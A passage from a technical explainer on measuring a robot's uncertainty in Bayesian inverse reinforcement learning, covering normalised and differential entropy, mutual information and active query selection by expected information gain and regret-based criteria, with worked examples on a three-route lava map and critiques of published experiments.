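A belief with an entropy of H bits is as uncertain as one spread evenly over 2^H hypotheses, so a walk along M leaves the robot with the equivalent of 3.5 hypotheses out of four, and a walk along L with 1.9. Different beliefs can have the same entropy. One bit, the equivalent of two hypotheses, could mean two hypotheses at 0.5 each, or one at 0.81 with the other three sharing the rest equally.

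Entropy also depends on the number of hypotheses. Two bits is complete ignorance about four hypotheses, but the maximum for 64 hypotheses is 6 bits, so a robot whose posterior over 64 has 2 bits of entropy has learned a lot. Dividing H by its maximum gives the normalised entropy, which runs from 0 to 1. Shannon called this ratio relative entropy, but most people now use that name for the KL divergence.

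In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, a simulated ground vehicle uses normalised entropy to decide how cautious to be. It drives in a village with grass, mud and asphalt. Each terrain has a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. A person drove the vehicle almost entirely on asphalt, in a part of the village without mud. For each terrain, the vehicle added up the posterior probabilities of the reward functions that share each weight value, then took the normalised entropy of the resulting distribution.

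| Prior | Grass | Mud | Asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.974 | 0.981 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Informative (Dirichlet) | 0.759 | 0.797 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The printed formula divides by log₂ 64, which is 6 bits. But a weight with four possible values has at most 2 bits of entropy, so dividing by 6 gives at most 1/3. Figures close to 1 must come from dividing by 2.

The robot is almost certain about the reward weight for asphalt and very uncertain about the weight for mud, which appears in none of the demonstrations. Under the informative prior, it looks more confident about mud even though the demonstrations are the same. The lower entropy comes from what the programmer put into the prior.

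If a terrain's normalised entropy reaches a threshold, the robot gives that terrain the worst-case weight of −2. Otherwise it uses the posterior mean. The threshold in the tests was 0.99, and no terrain reached it, so the robot always used the posterior mean. It spent less time in the mud than a robot trained with maximum entropy IRL, which had left the weight for mud at 0. With the uniform prior, the share of time in mud was 21% against 31% in one scenario, and zero against 17% and 90% in the other two. The robot avoided mud because mud's posterior mean was −0.69. That mean was probably negative in large part because the four allowed values average −0.5. The experiment therefore supports using the posterior mean, but it didn't test the entropy rule. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2.

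Entropies computed separately for each weight also miss any dependence between the weights. Suppose mud and grass each have a weight of 0 or −1 with equal probability, and the robot knows the two weights are the same. Each weight has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the pair, because learning one weight determines the other. Shannon proved that the entropy of a pair of variables is never more than the sum of their individual entropies, and equals that sum only when the variables are independent.

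### How a demonstration can raise entropy

Evidence usually makes the robot more confident, but a surprising observation can make it less confident. A belief of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 over three hypotheses has an entropy of 0.57 bits. If the robot then sees something that rules out the first hypothesis, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.5 each and the entropy rises to 1 bit.

The same thing happens on the three-route map. After the person walks L, the posterior has an entropy of 0.89 bits and gives A a probability of 0.76. If the person then walks M, the probability of A drops to 0.60, B rises from 0.22 to 0.38, and the entropy rises to 1.05 bits. The second walk is still useful because the robot learns that it had been too sure of A. *A Note About Negative Information* (Gureckis Lab, 2021) explains that the statistician Dennis Lindley defined the information from one experimental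 result as the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. By that definition, the second walk provides −0.16 bits. Someone planning an experiment cares more about the average information over all possible results.

That average can't be negative. Let θ be the hypothesis and D the next demonstration. The robot gives each possible demonstration d a probability P(d), and the expected fall in entropy is

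$$I(\theta; D) = H(\theta) - \sum_d P(d)\, H(\theta \mid d) = \sum_{\theta, d} P(\theta, d) \log_2 \frac{P(\theta, d)}{P(\theta)\, P(d)} .$$

This quantity is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the demonstration. To see that it is never below zero, turn the fraction upside down, which changes the sign. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

$$-I(\theta; D) = \sum_{\theta, d} P(\theta, d) \log_2 \frac{P(\theta)\, P(d)}{P(\theta, d)} \le \log_2 \sum_{\theta, d} P(\theta)\, P(d) = 0 .$$

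The sum leaves out any combinations with zero probability, which can only make its logarithm smaller. The mutual information is zero when the person would choose each route with the same probability under every hypothesis, as at β = 0.

Before any demonstration on the three-route map, the robot predicts S with probability 0.456, M with 0.306 and L with 0.237. The expected entropy after one demonstration is 0.456 × 1.45 + 0.306 × 1.79 + 0.237 × 0.89 = 1.42 bits, so the mutual information is 0.58 bits. Shannon wrote that "the uncertainty of *y* is never increased by knowledge of *x*." He had defined the uncertainty given *x* as an average, so a single observation can still increase the entropy.

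The average also relies on the robot's own predictions. After one walk along L, the robot expects the next one to reduce its entropy from 0.89 to 0.68 bits. But if the person's true weights are those of B, the average entropy after the walks they would really take is 0.97 bits. The entropy then rises on average, even though the robot has the right model of the person and the true hypothesis is on its list. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) makes this distinction in general. An average over data simulated by the model is only an estimate of the average over data from the real source.

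### Continuous weights

If the lava weight can be any number, the robot has a probability density p(w) instead of a list, and the sum becomes an integral:

$$h = -\int p(w) \log_2 p(w)\, dw .$$

This is differential entropy, which can be negative, unlike discrete entropy. The entropy of a uniform density over an interval is log₂ of the interval's width, so a width of 1 gives 0 bits and a width of 0.5 gives −1 bit. A Gaussian has an entropy of about log₂ σ + 2.05, which is negative when the standard deviation σ is below 0.24. The entropy falls without limit as the robot approaches exact knowledge of the weight, so zero has no special meaning and doesn't indicate that the robot is sure.

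The entropy also depends on the unit of reward. In the 2024 grid of Bajgar and colleagues, a uniform prior over the three unknown rewards, each between −100 and 0, has an entropy of 3 × log₂ 100, or 19.9 bits. If they had measured rewards in units of 100, the same prior would have had an entropy of 0 bits. Changing the unit doesn't affect comparisons, because it adds the same constant to every entropy, and the constant cancels when the robot subtracts one entropy from another.

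A change that stretches some parts of the scale more than others does not cancel. Suppose the robot is estimating how many extra steps the person would take to avoid a lava cell, and starts with a uniform density between 1 and 7. The direct route crosses two lava cells. Avoiding one of them takes 2 extra steps, and avoiding the other takes 4 more. A person who never errs will cross both cells if the number is below 2, one cell if it is between 2 and 4, and neither if it is above 4. One could reasonably measure the same quantity on a logarithmic scale instead, where doubling it always covers the same distance.

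| Belief about the cost | Probability | Entropy, cost in steps | Entropy, log₂ of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the walk: 1 to 7 | | 2.58 | 1.28 |
| After crossing two cells: 1 to 2 | 1/6 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| After crossing one cell: 2 to 4 | 1/3 | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| After crossing none: 4 to 7 | 1/2 | 1.58 | −0.33 |
| Average after the walk | | 1.13 | −0.18 |

The robot is most confident after the person crosses both lava cells if the scale is in steps, but after the person crosses neither if the scale is logarithmic. The scale also changes how much a single walk lowers the entropy. Crossing both cells lowers it by 2.58 bits on the step scale and 1.31 bits on the logarithmic scale. Only the average reduction is the same on both, at 1.46 bits.

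Shannon wrote that the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on the coordinate system, but that the difference between two entropies does not. The second claim is true for the averaged quantities he was working with, but not always for the difference between the entropies of the prior and a single posterior. In his formula, a change of coordinates adds the average of the logarithm of the stretch at each point. A single posterior puts its probability in different places from the prior, so its entropy can change by a different amount. Over all possible demonstrations, the posteriors average to the prior, so the extra terms cancel.

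Researchers who want to convert differential entropy to a score between 0 and 1 have to choose its limits. In *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (2025), the learner clips differential entropy to the range from 0 to 10, rescales it, and subtracts the result from 1 to get its confidence. The researchers report that the vast majority of values fell inside that range. However, the rule would treat every negative entropy as complete confidence, and whether a density's entropy is negative depends on the units. The navigation robot's designers avoided the problem by using a finite list, partly because they considered differential entropy hard to interpret.

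A finite list has a milder version of the same problem. If the robot replaces every hypothesis with ten near-copies that share its probability equally, all its entropies rise by log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the differences between them don't change. But suppose it splits only B, into lava weights of −2.01 and −1.99. The entropy is now 2.25 bits before any demonstration and 2.26 bits after a walk along M. The same walk lowered the entropy by 0.21 bits on the original list, but now raises it slightly because it moves probability towards B, which has two entries.

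### What entropy ignores, and what other measures pick up

The formula uses only the probabilities, so swapping them among the hypotheses doesn't change the entropy. A robot that gives A a probability of 0.76 will plan a route around the lava. If it gave that probability to D instead, and the other three probabilities to the other hypotheses, the entropy would still be 0.89 bits, but the robot would walk straight through the lava.

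Entropy also does not depend on the distance between hypotheses. A posterior split evenly between lava weights of −4 and −2 has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does one split evenly between −4 and +1. Nor does entropy measure how much reward the robot would lose by acting on the wrong hypothesis. An even split between C and D has 1 bit, but S is the best route under both, so the robot loses nothing by choosing it. With A at 0.9 and D at 0.1, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, but the robot's best choice is L, which earns 6 points less than S if D is true.

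Whether this matters depends on what the robot has to do. Suppose it must state a probability for every hypothesis and then receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one. Its expected penalty is lowest if it states its real beliefs, and that lowest value is H. In this sense, entropy is the right measure for someone who wants to know the reward itself. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy for that purpose, giving examples such as studying what drivers prefer, but uses a different objective when the aim is a plan that works well. H is also only the expected penalty. After a walk along L, the robot expects a penalty of 0.89 bits, but the actual penalty will be 2.16 bits if B is true and 8.77 bits if D is.

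Bickford Smith and colleagues apply this reasoning to any decision. They start from the decision-maker's loss function and define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any choice can achieve. If the robot must name a single lava weight and its loss is the squared error, its best answer is the mean and its uncertainty is the variance. If it must pick one hypothesis and its loss is 1 for a wrong choice and 0 for a right one, its uncertainty is 1 minus the top probability. These measures can rank the same posteriors differently.

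| Demonstrations | Entropy (bits) | Top probability | Standard deviation of lava weight | Smallest set with at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1.92 | A, B, C, D |
| M | 1.79 | 0.47 | 1.59 | A, B, C |
| S | 1.45 | 0.48 | 1.01 | B, C, D |
| M twice | 1.33 | 0.68 | 1.19 | A, B, C |
| M and L | 1.05 | 0.60 | 1.03 | A, B |
| L | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.95 | A, B |

Two walks along M leave more entropy than one along M and one along L, but also a higher top probability. A single walk along S leaves more entropy than either pair but a lower standard deviation, because most of the probability is on C and D, whose lava weights are only one point apart.

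The top probability is the easiest of these to explain, but it discards the most information. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about predictions, where a penalty based only on whether the prediction is right or wrong captures only disagreement about which outcome is most likely. Suppose the robot is split between C and D. Both hypotheses make S the most likely route, so by this measure the robot has nothing left to learn about its prediction, even though it still doesn't know whether the person enjoys lava.

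Unlike entropy, the standard deviation is in the same units as the reward, so a planner can subtract it from the reward. Bajgar and colleagues show this in their work on variational inference, using a gridworld where the robot knows the reward of every cell except one. Its prior for that cell has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The robot sees one demonstration, which leaves open whether the best plan is to go up through the unknown cell or around it. When the robot scores each plan by its mean minus two standard deviations, the value of going up drops to 2.7, so the robot goes around.

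A credible set, or for continuous weights a credible interval, contains a stated share of the posterior probability. It shows where the plausible hypotheses are as well as how many remain. After a walk along L, for example, the 90% set excludes every hypothesis in which the person doesn't mind lava. With several weights, the set is a region, and its shape matters. For independent Gaussian weights, the entropy depends only on the product of the standard deviations, so two weights with standard deviations of 0.01 and 100 have the same entropy as two with standard deviations of 1. A robot could therefore reach any entropy, however low, by learning one weight very precisely while knowing almost nothing about the other.

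The learner in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by keeping a confidence ellipsoid, a region with a separate width in every direction. The ellipsoid is a statistical bound, not a posterior, but it shows which combinations of weights the demonstrations have determined. In some directions the demonstrations provide no information, however many the expert gives. For example, they can't reveal the reward in a cell that the expert can't reach.

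Critics of entropy have turned some of these complaints into axioms, for instance that a wider spread should mean more uncertainty, and that shifting a distribution without changing its spread should leave the uncertainty unchanged. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that, for distributions over predicted probabilities, each axiom is really a requirement on the loss. Logarithmic loss is more sensitive when probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so shifting a distribution towards either end changes the uncertainty even if the spread stays the same. This seems right, but the choice of loss then needs justifying, and someone building a robot to cross lava has no obvious reason to choose logarithmic loss.

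The KL divergence from the prior measures how far the demonstrations have moved the robot's belief:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{\text{prior}_i} .$$

Researchers who study exploration call this divergence Bayesian surprise, as in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). With four equally likely hypotheses it equals 2 − H, so it gives no information beyond the entropy. With the prior that gave C a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, three walks along M lower the entropy by only 0.09 bits, from 1.36 to 1.27. But the robot now favours B instead of C, and the divergence is 0.98 bits. The divergence is never negative, and for continuous weights it doesn't change when the weights are rescaled. However, it doesn't show how much the robot still has to learn, and it stays near zero if a strong prior was right.

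### The entropy of the person's choices

The person's behaviour also has an entropy, which can stay high even when the robot knows the reward exactly. If the robot were certain of B, its posterior entropy would be 0, but a person with those weights would take M only 58% of the time, and their choice of route would have an entropy of 1.41 bits.

With all four hypotheses at 1/4, the robot's prediction of the next route has an entropy of 1.53 bits. If the robot knew the hypothesis, the entropy would be 0.95 bits on average. The difference is 0.58 bits, the same mutual information as before, because mutual information is the same whether we measure what the route reveals about the hypothesis or the reverse. Machine-learning researchers often call the 0.95 bits aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to chance, and the 0.58 bits epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to lack of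 knowledge. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that the second figure is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data will eventually remove from the prediction. The estimate can be far off when data are scarce.

The 6-by-6 grid that Bajgar and colleagues used in 2024 contains an extreme case, a corner jail that the agent can never leave. All five actions there have the same result, so the person chooses among them at random, and the choice has an entropy of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Knowing every reward on the map would not reduce this entropy, which is a serious problem for methods that use action entropy to choose demonstrations.

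*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a measure that falls between reward entropy and action entropy. For each cell and action, the robot calculates the probability that the person takes that action under each reward function. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, computes the entropy of its belief about which interval contains the probability, and averages over the actions. In the jail this entropy is zero, because each action has a probability of 1/5 under every reward function. The measure doesn't distinguish reward functions that predict nearly the same behaviour. If the robot applied it to whole routes on the three-route map, A and C would fall into the same interval for M, because both give it a probability of 0.265.

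### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues maximises the entropy of the predicted paths and does not produce a posterior over rewards. On the three-route map, suppose the step weight is fixed at −1 and the person walks M twice. The fitted lava weight must then predict an average of one lava cell per walk, as in the demonstrations. A weight of −2 does this, because it makes S and L equally likely. The predicted paths then have an entropy of 1.41 bits.

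If the person walks M ten times, the average stays at one lava cell, the fitted weight at −2, and the entropy of the paths at 1.41 bits. Over the same ten walks, the entropy of the Bayesian robot's posterior falls from 2 bits to 0.01. The path entropy describes how variable the person's behaviour is, and it does not depend on how many walks the robot has seen.

Maximum entropy IRL and Bayesian IRL are easy to confuse because they share a likelihood. The navigation experiment with grass, mud and asphalt used maximum entropy IRL as the likelihood for the Bayesian robot, and also used it alone to train a second robot, which drove through the mud. The second robot's weight for mud was 0 because training started there and the demonstrations, which contained no mud, did not change it. Nothing in its output distinguished that 0 from a learned weight. The Bayesian robot's posterior for the mud weight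 had a normalised entropy of 0.98, which showed that the weight was still almost unknown.

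## Choosing demonstrations that are expected to lower entropy

The ground vehicle in the village learned almost nothing about mud because its demonstrator drove in a part of the village without any. If the vehicle could have chosen where the next demonstration began, it could have picked a spot beside a muddy field. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced methods for making this choice, aiming to reduce the number of demonstrations an expert has to give. The field is now called active IRL.

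### Expected information gain

A query is a situation that the robot presents to the person, such as a start cell or a pair of routes to compare. The expected information gain (EIG) of a query ξ is the average drop in entropy over the reward weights that the robot predicts from the answer, which equals the mutual information between the weights and the answer. The robot computes the EIG of every query it could make and picks the query with the highest value. It looks only one query ahead, because planning a whole series would mean considering every possible sequence of answers.

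On the three-route map, asking for a demonstration is expected to lower the entropy by 0.58 bits, from 2 to 1.42. The robot could also offer the person just two of the routes.

| Query | Expected entropy afterwards (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between S and L | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| Demonstrate any route | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| Choose between S and M | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| Choose between M and L | 1.69 | 0.31 |

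The best query leaves out the middle route, M. When M is available, people with the weights of A or C take it 27% of the time, so observing a walk along M does not help distinguish the two groups. Without M, the first group takes L and the second takes S, each 98% of the time.

Choosing a start cell can have the same effect as restricting the options. If S and M share a corridor and the robot starts the person inside it, only those two routes remain, and the expected gain is 0.38 bits.

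Minimising the expected posterior entropy is the same as maximising the expected log probability of the true reward. A robot that pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true hypothesis expects to pay H, so the expected log probability of the truth is −H. Averaging over the possible answers d gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta, d}\big[\log_2 P(\theta \mid d, \xi)\big] = -\sum_d P(d \mid \xi)\, H(\theta \mid d, \xi).$$

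One demonstration on the three-route map raises the expected log probability of the true hypothesis from −2 to −1.42, which corresponds to a rise in its geometric mean probability from 0.25 to 0.37. The improvement depends on which hypothesis is true. The expected log probability rises to −0.96 if the person's weights are those of A, but only to −1.74 if they are those of B, because walkers of every type take M fairly often. The calculation assumes that the true hypothesis is on the robot's list.

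### Estimating the gain by simulation

With four hypotheses and three routes, the robot can add up all 12 combinations. On larger problems it has to estimate the gain. In their 2024 study of active IRL, Bajgar and colleagues used nested Monte Carlo estimation, which works as follows for each possible start cell:

1. Draw a set of reward functions from the current posterior.
2. For each one, work out how a Boltzmann-rational person with that reward would act, and simulate a few demonstrations from the start cell.
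3. For each simulated demonstration, compute its probability under the reward function that produced it, and its average probability under all the reward functions in the set.
4. Divide the first probability by the second, take the logarithm, and average the results over all the simulated demonstrations.

If the robot draws A on the three-route map and simulates a walk along L, the two probabilities are 0.721 and 0.237, so the walk contributes 1.60 bits to the average. If it draws A and simulates a walk along M, the probabilities are 0.265 and 0.306, so the walk contributes −0.21 bits. With enough draws, the average approaches 0.58 bits.

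Comparing likelihoods this way saves the robot from recomputing its posterior after every simulated demonstration. The probabilities of chance events appear in both likelihoods and cancel. The experiments used 20 reward functions and two demonstrations for each. Since the average in step 3 includes the reward function that produced the demonstration, no simulated demonstration can contribute more than log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

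Simulating equally often from every cell wastes simulations on cells that are clearly uninformative. Bajgar and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimisation, which starts with a few simulations from every cell and then adds more where the estimated gain plus three standard deviations is highest. Uniform simulation needed about twice as many simulations to reach the same posterior entropy. Bayesian optimisation raised the time per query from 6.2 to 6.6 seconds, while sampling the posterior took about 20 seconds with either method.

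### The mud, water and lava experiments

Bajgar and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of grid. The first was the 6-by-6 map with unknown rewards for mud, water and lava. The robot knew the type of every cell, that an ordinary path cell was worth −1, and that the goal was worth 100 and ended the episode. It started without demonstrations. The second was a 7-by-7 grid where each cell had its own reward, drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and some cells ended the episode. The robot started this test with one demonstration from the top left corner. The demonstrator in both tests was a program with β = 1. The researchers ran the first test with 10 random sets of rewards and the second with 16.

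They compared expected information gain with four alternatives:

- picking the start cell at random;
- picking the cell where the robot's belief about the Q-values had the highest entropy;
- picking the cell with the highest expected information gain but asking for a single move there;
- picking the start cell from which the person's predicted actions had the highest total entropy, a rule that Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed in 2023.

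After each query they measured the entropy of the posterior over the rewards. They also computed the policy with the highest expected reward under that posterior and measured its return, the true reward it would collect on average.

Choosing whole demonstrations by expected information gain did better than random starts and both entropy rules, on both measures and both kinds of grid. The Q-value rule beat random starts at first on the 6-by-6 map, then fell behind because it kept returning to cells where further demonstrations could not remove the uncertainty. On the 7-by-7 grids, it was never better than random starts.

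Whole demonstrations gave the robot more information per query than single moves, but they took more of the person's time. When the robot could request as many separate moves as a demonstration contained, the separate moves were more informative, presumably because a long walk passes through cells where the robot can already predict the person's move. On the 6-by-6 map this difference mostly disappeared, since nearly all the information came from a few cells. The better choice in practice depends on how much effort each requires, and a driver would probably rather drive for five minutes than label hundreds of separate moments.

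These tests favour the method, because the simulated demonstrator followed exactly the model the robot assumed and the true rewards were drawn from the robot's prior. The method also needs a posterior with the right spread. Bajgar and colleagues tried the variational approach of Chan and van der Schaar but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing queries.

### The jail cell

The rule of Kweon and colleagues failed completely on the 6-by-6 map because of the corner jail, where the person acts at random and each action has an entropy of 2.32 bits. An episode in the jail never ends, so the researchers cut these demonstrations off at 15 steps, for a total entropy of 34.8 bits. The rule selected the jail as its first start cell. That demonstration gave the robot no information about mud, water or lava, so the robot's belief stayed the same and the rule selected the jail again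 every time.

Starting the person where their route is hardest to predict can produce a demonstration that tells the robot nothing about the weights. Suppose that on the three-route map the robot can also start the person in a second cell, from which three routes lead to the goal, all with the same number of steps and lava cells. The person takes each route with probability 1/3 under every hypothesis about the weights, so the expected information gain is zero. The entropy of the predicted route is 1.58 bits from this cell and 1.53 bits from the usual start, so a rule that looks for unpredictable behaviour still picks the second cell. At the usual start, 0.58 of the 1.53 bits come from not knowing the weights, so the expected information gain is 0.58 bits.

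The problem also appears in grids without a jail. On the 7-by-7 grids, the action-entropy rule was better than random at first and then levelled off. This is probably because the early unpredictability came partly from the robot's ignorance, while the remaining unpredictability came increasingly from the demonstrator's own randomness.

Entropy-seeking queries go back to Lopes and colleagues, who used a different rule. Their robot measures its uncertainty about how probable each action is, which falls between reward entropy and action entropy, and asks about the cell where this uncertainty, averaged over actions, is highest. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) compares this to consulting a committee, where each sampled reward function is an expert and the robot asks about the cell on which the experts disagree most.

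The experts never disagree in the jail, so the score there is zero. In 2024, Bajgar and colleagues gave the jail as an example of a weakness in the 2009 rule too, but the rule's formula doesn't imply that weakness. Lopes and colleagues had even discussed cells where all the possible reward functions lead to the same behaviour. In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues attributed the jail failure only to the 2023 rule.

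### Seeking information about regret

A robot that only has to act well doesn't need to know every reward. Once it knows that lava is worse than a short detour, it has no practical reason to find out whether the penalty for lava is 40 points or 90. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that queries should instead target the robot's regret, the true reward it loses by following its current policy rather than the best one. Their method, ActiveVaR, computes the regret from each cell under many reward functions drawn from the posterior. It then takes a high percentile of these values, such as the 95th, and asks for the right action in the cell where that percentile is largest. When the percentile is below a chosen limit in every cell, the robot can stop asking.

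On 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the lost reward faster than the 2009 rule. A smaller example on a map with coloured cells suggests why. Both methods started with the same query. The 2009 rule then queried another cell next to a blue one, although the robot could not avoid blue from anywhere on that side of the map. ActiveVaR instead queried a cell next to a yellow one, where the answer could change the robot's route.

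Bajgar and colleagues describe a case in which ActiveVaR queries the wrong cell. The robot passes through two cells and chooses between two moves in each. In the first cell one move earns 2 points and the other loses 2, and in the second cell one earns 10 and the other loses 10, but the robot doesn't know which is which. ActiveVaR queries the first cell because the possible regret from there includes both mistakes and is therefore largest, even though an answer about the second cell would prevent a much larger loss.

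They also criticise the 2009 rule for selecting cells where the robot already knows the best action. In their example, one action is worth 1 point and the other is worth either 5 or 7. With β = 2, the person takes the better action with a probability above 0.999 either way, but the two probabilities differ slightly. Bajgar and colleagues count this as 1 bit of uncertainty, more than the 0.86 bits they calculate for a cell where the best action is unknown. However, the 2009 rule sorts probabilities into intervals. With ten intervals, the number used in the 2025 experiments, both probabilities fall into the top one, so the score is zero. The objection holds for less extreme values. If the better action is ahead by either 0.25 or 1.5 points, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.95, and the rule selects a cell where the robot has nothing useful to learn.

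Their own method, PAC-EIG, chooses demonstrations that are expected to be informative about regret. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", here meaning that regret is below a limit ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In each cell, the robot's current policy takes the action that is most likely to be optimal. The robot compares this action with each alternative and labels it correct if the alternative is no better, approximately correct if the alternative is better by up to a set margin, and not correct if the alternative is better by more than that. The robot is uncertain about these labels because it is uncertain about the reward. PAC-EIG picks the start cell whose demonstration has the highest expected information gain about the labels. Reward-EIG is the version that targets the reward itself, as in the 2024 experiments.

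The labels have to cover individual actions, because a robot can know the size of its regret without knowing how to reduce it. Suppose one action is worth 0 points, and of two others, one is worth 50 and the other −100, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Its best choice is the action worth 0, since picking one of the others at random would lose 25 points on average. Its regret is then 50 whichever of the others is the good one. A rule that scored questions by how much they reveal about total regret would give no value to asking which action is good, although the person's answer would let the robot gain 50 points.

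The two aims lead to different values for another demonstration on the three-route map if the robot has narrowed the hypotheses down to C and D, with a probability of 1/2 each. The demonstration has an expected information gain of 0.03 bits about the weights, so it still has some value under Reward-EIG. It has no value under PAC-EIG because S is the best route under both hypotheses.

Bajgar and colleagues also proved that PAC-EIG eventually reaches its target. As long as no policy meets the standard, there is some cell where the robot's action has a real chance of being clearly wrong. The person would act differently there if it were, so a query about that cell has at least a minimum expected information gain. The robot's initial uncertainty about the labels is finite, so the expected number of queries is at most

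$$\frac{4 \ln 3\; |S|^2 |A|^3 (|A|-1)^4}{\delta\left(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2},$$

where |S| is the number of cells, |A| is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already given a bound for an active method, but Bajgar and colleagues say that theirs is the first to limit the policy's regret when the demonstrator makes mistakes. The bound is extremely loose. For the largest grid in their experiments, with ε and δ both at 0.1, it comes to about nine trillion queries. They do not claim that it is tight, and its main use is to show that PAC-EIG can't get stuck in a jail.

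Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG both found an optimal policy on the mud, water and lava map within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. On 8-by-8 grids with random rewards, where the robot could start in any cell, the two methods lowered both entropy and regret about equally well, and ActiveVaR roughly matched them. The action-entropy rule stopped improving after about 50 queries.

The results differed on 10-by-10 grids with only two possible start cells. Much of such a grid is irrelevant because a good policy never goes there. The most successful method was a version of PAC-EIG that weights the regret in each cell by how often the robot's policy would visit it. By the 50th query, its true regret was zero and it had met the 0.1 standard. Reward-EIG, ActiveVaR and unweighted PAC-EIG all ended up with more regret. Ignoring parts of the map that the robot will never visit therefore mattered more than switching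 from reward to regret. The entropy figures for these grids are approximate. The entropy of a belief about 100 rewards is hard to estimate from samples, so Bajgar and colleagues used the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to the samples.

### When the demonstrations were careless

Expected information gain depends on the robot's current belief, and a careless demonstrator can make that belief both confident and wrong. Suppose a person walks along L twice because they like the view, and the robot now gives A a probability of 0.92. The expected gain from asking the person to choose between S and L falls from 0.63 bits before the walks to 0.11 bits after them, so the robot has little reason to ask, even though the answer could correct its belief.

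*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for a robot arm that learns from demonstrations and then asks which of two movements the person prefers. People can't pay attention to everything at once, so someone who shows the arm how to carry coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget about the people nearby. The robot uses earlier methods to sort the features into those the person demonstrated well, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps its belief about the first group, discards what it inferred about the second, and assumes that the weights of the third are close to zero. It then picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which will usually concern a neglected feature because the belief is now widest there.

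In simulations, this improved the true reward of the movements the robot rated highest by an average of 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%. Much of the improvement seems to come from discarding misleading evidence, which deliberately raises the entropy before the robot tries to lower it. That would make no sense if the robot's model of the person were right.

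The sorting can also go wrong. If the robot discards its belief about a feature that the person demonstrated well, it starts with a worse estimate and needs several questions to recover. In a study with 12 participants, both the revised belief and a short explanation of what the robot was unsure about led to better rewards, but the researchers gave the robot the correct sorting. In the simulations, the explanations had a drawback when the person attended only to the neglected feature, because their answers didn't show how to weigh it against the others. With one neglected feature, the robot's performance peaked early and then declined.

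### Choosing the map as well as the start

Some uncertainty can remain no matter where the person starts. On the first invented map, no walk could distinguish the lava-averse hypothesis from the stroller hypothesis, so a demonstration there has an expected information gain of zero if the robot considers only those two. Removing the lava raises the expected gain to 0.77 bits, out of a possible 1, when β is 1.

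*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a learner that chooses among environments with the same reward but different dynamics, such as mazes with walls in different places. It first collects demonstrations in each environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide its choices. It then picks the environment that would reveal the most about the most uncertain parts of the reward. In the experiments, each environment's score was a log-determinant, which for a Gaussian belief is proportional to the fall in entropy.

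The researchers proved that after the first phase, the worst loss in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 over the number of demonstrations, regardless of the number of environments. In a new environment, some loss may remain no matter how many demonstrations are given, because the new environment may depend on parts of the reward that none of the old ones reveal.

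The experiments used sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of different value. A learner that chose actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match one that took the mazes in turn and used 100. The version with the initial phase caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The proof relies on that phase, but in these mazes it mostly delayed the useful queries.

The active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked the way to all three goals. The demonstrator then wandered at random, like the prisoner in the jail cell. The prisoner would behave randomly under any reward function, but a demonstrator in one of these mazes who preferred some of the reachable cells would have spent more time in them. The wandering therefore showed that all the reachable cells had the same reward.

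## When high entropy is harmless: equivalent rewards and bounds on regret

On the first invented map, the robot cannot learn from any number of walks whether the person is lava-averse or a stroller, so the posterior stays split between the two and its entropy never reaches zero. This uncertainty is harmless if the robot only has to choose a route on that map, because the long route is best under both hypotheses. It becomes a problem only when the robot uses the reward for something on which the two hypotheses disagree.

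### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

If someone always takes the best path, multiplying all their reward weights by the same positive number doesn't change what they do. On the three-route map, hypothesis A gives routes S, M and L rewards of −12, −9 and −8. Doubling both weights gives −24, −18 and −16, and L is still the best route.

Another harmless change is potential-based shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every cell s, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

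$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

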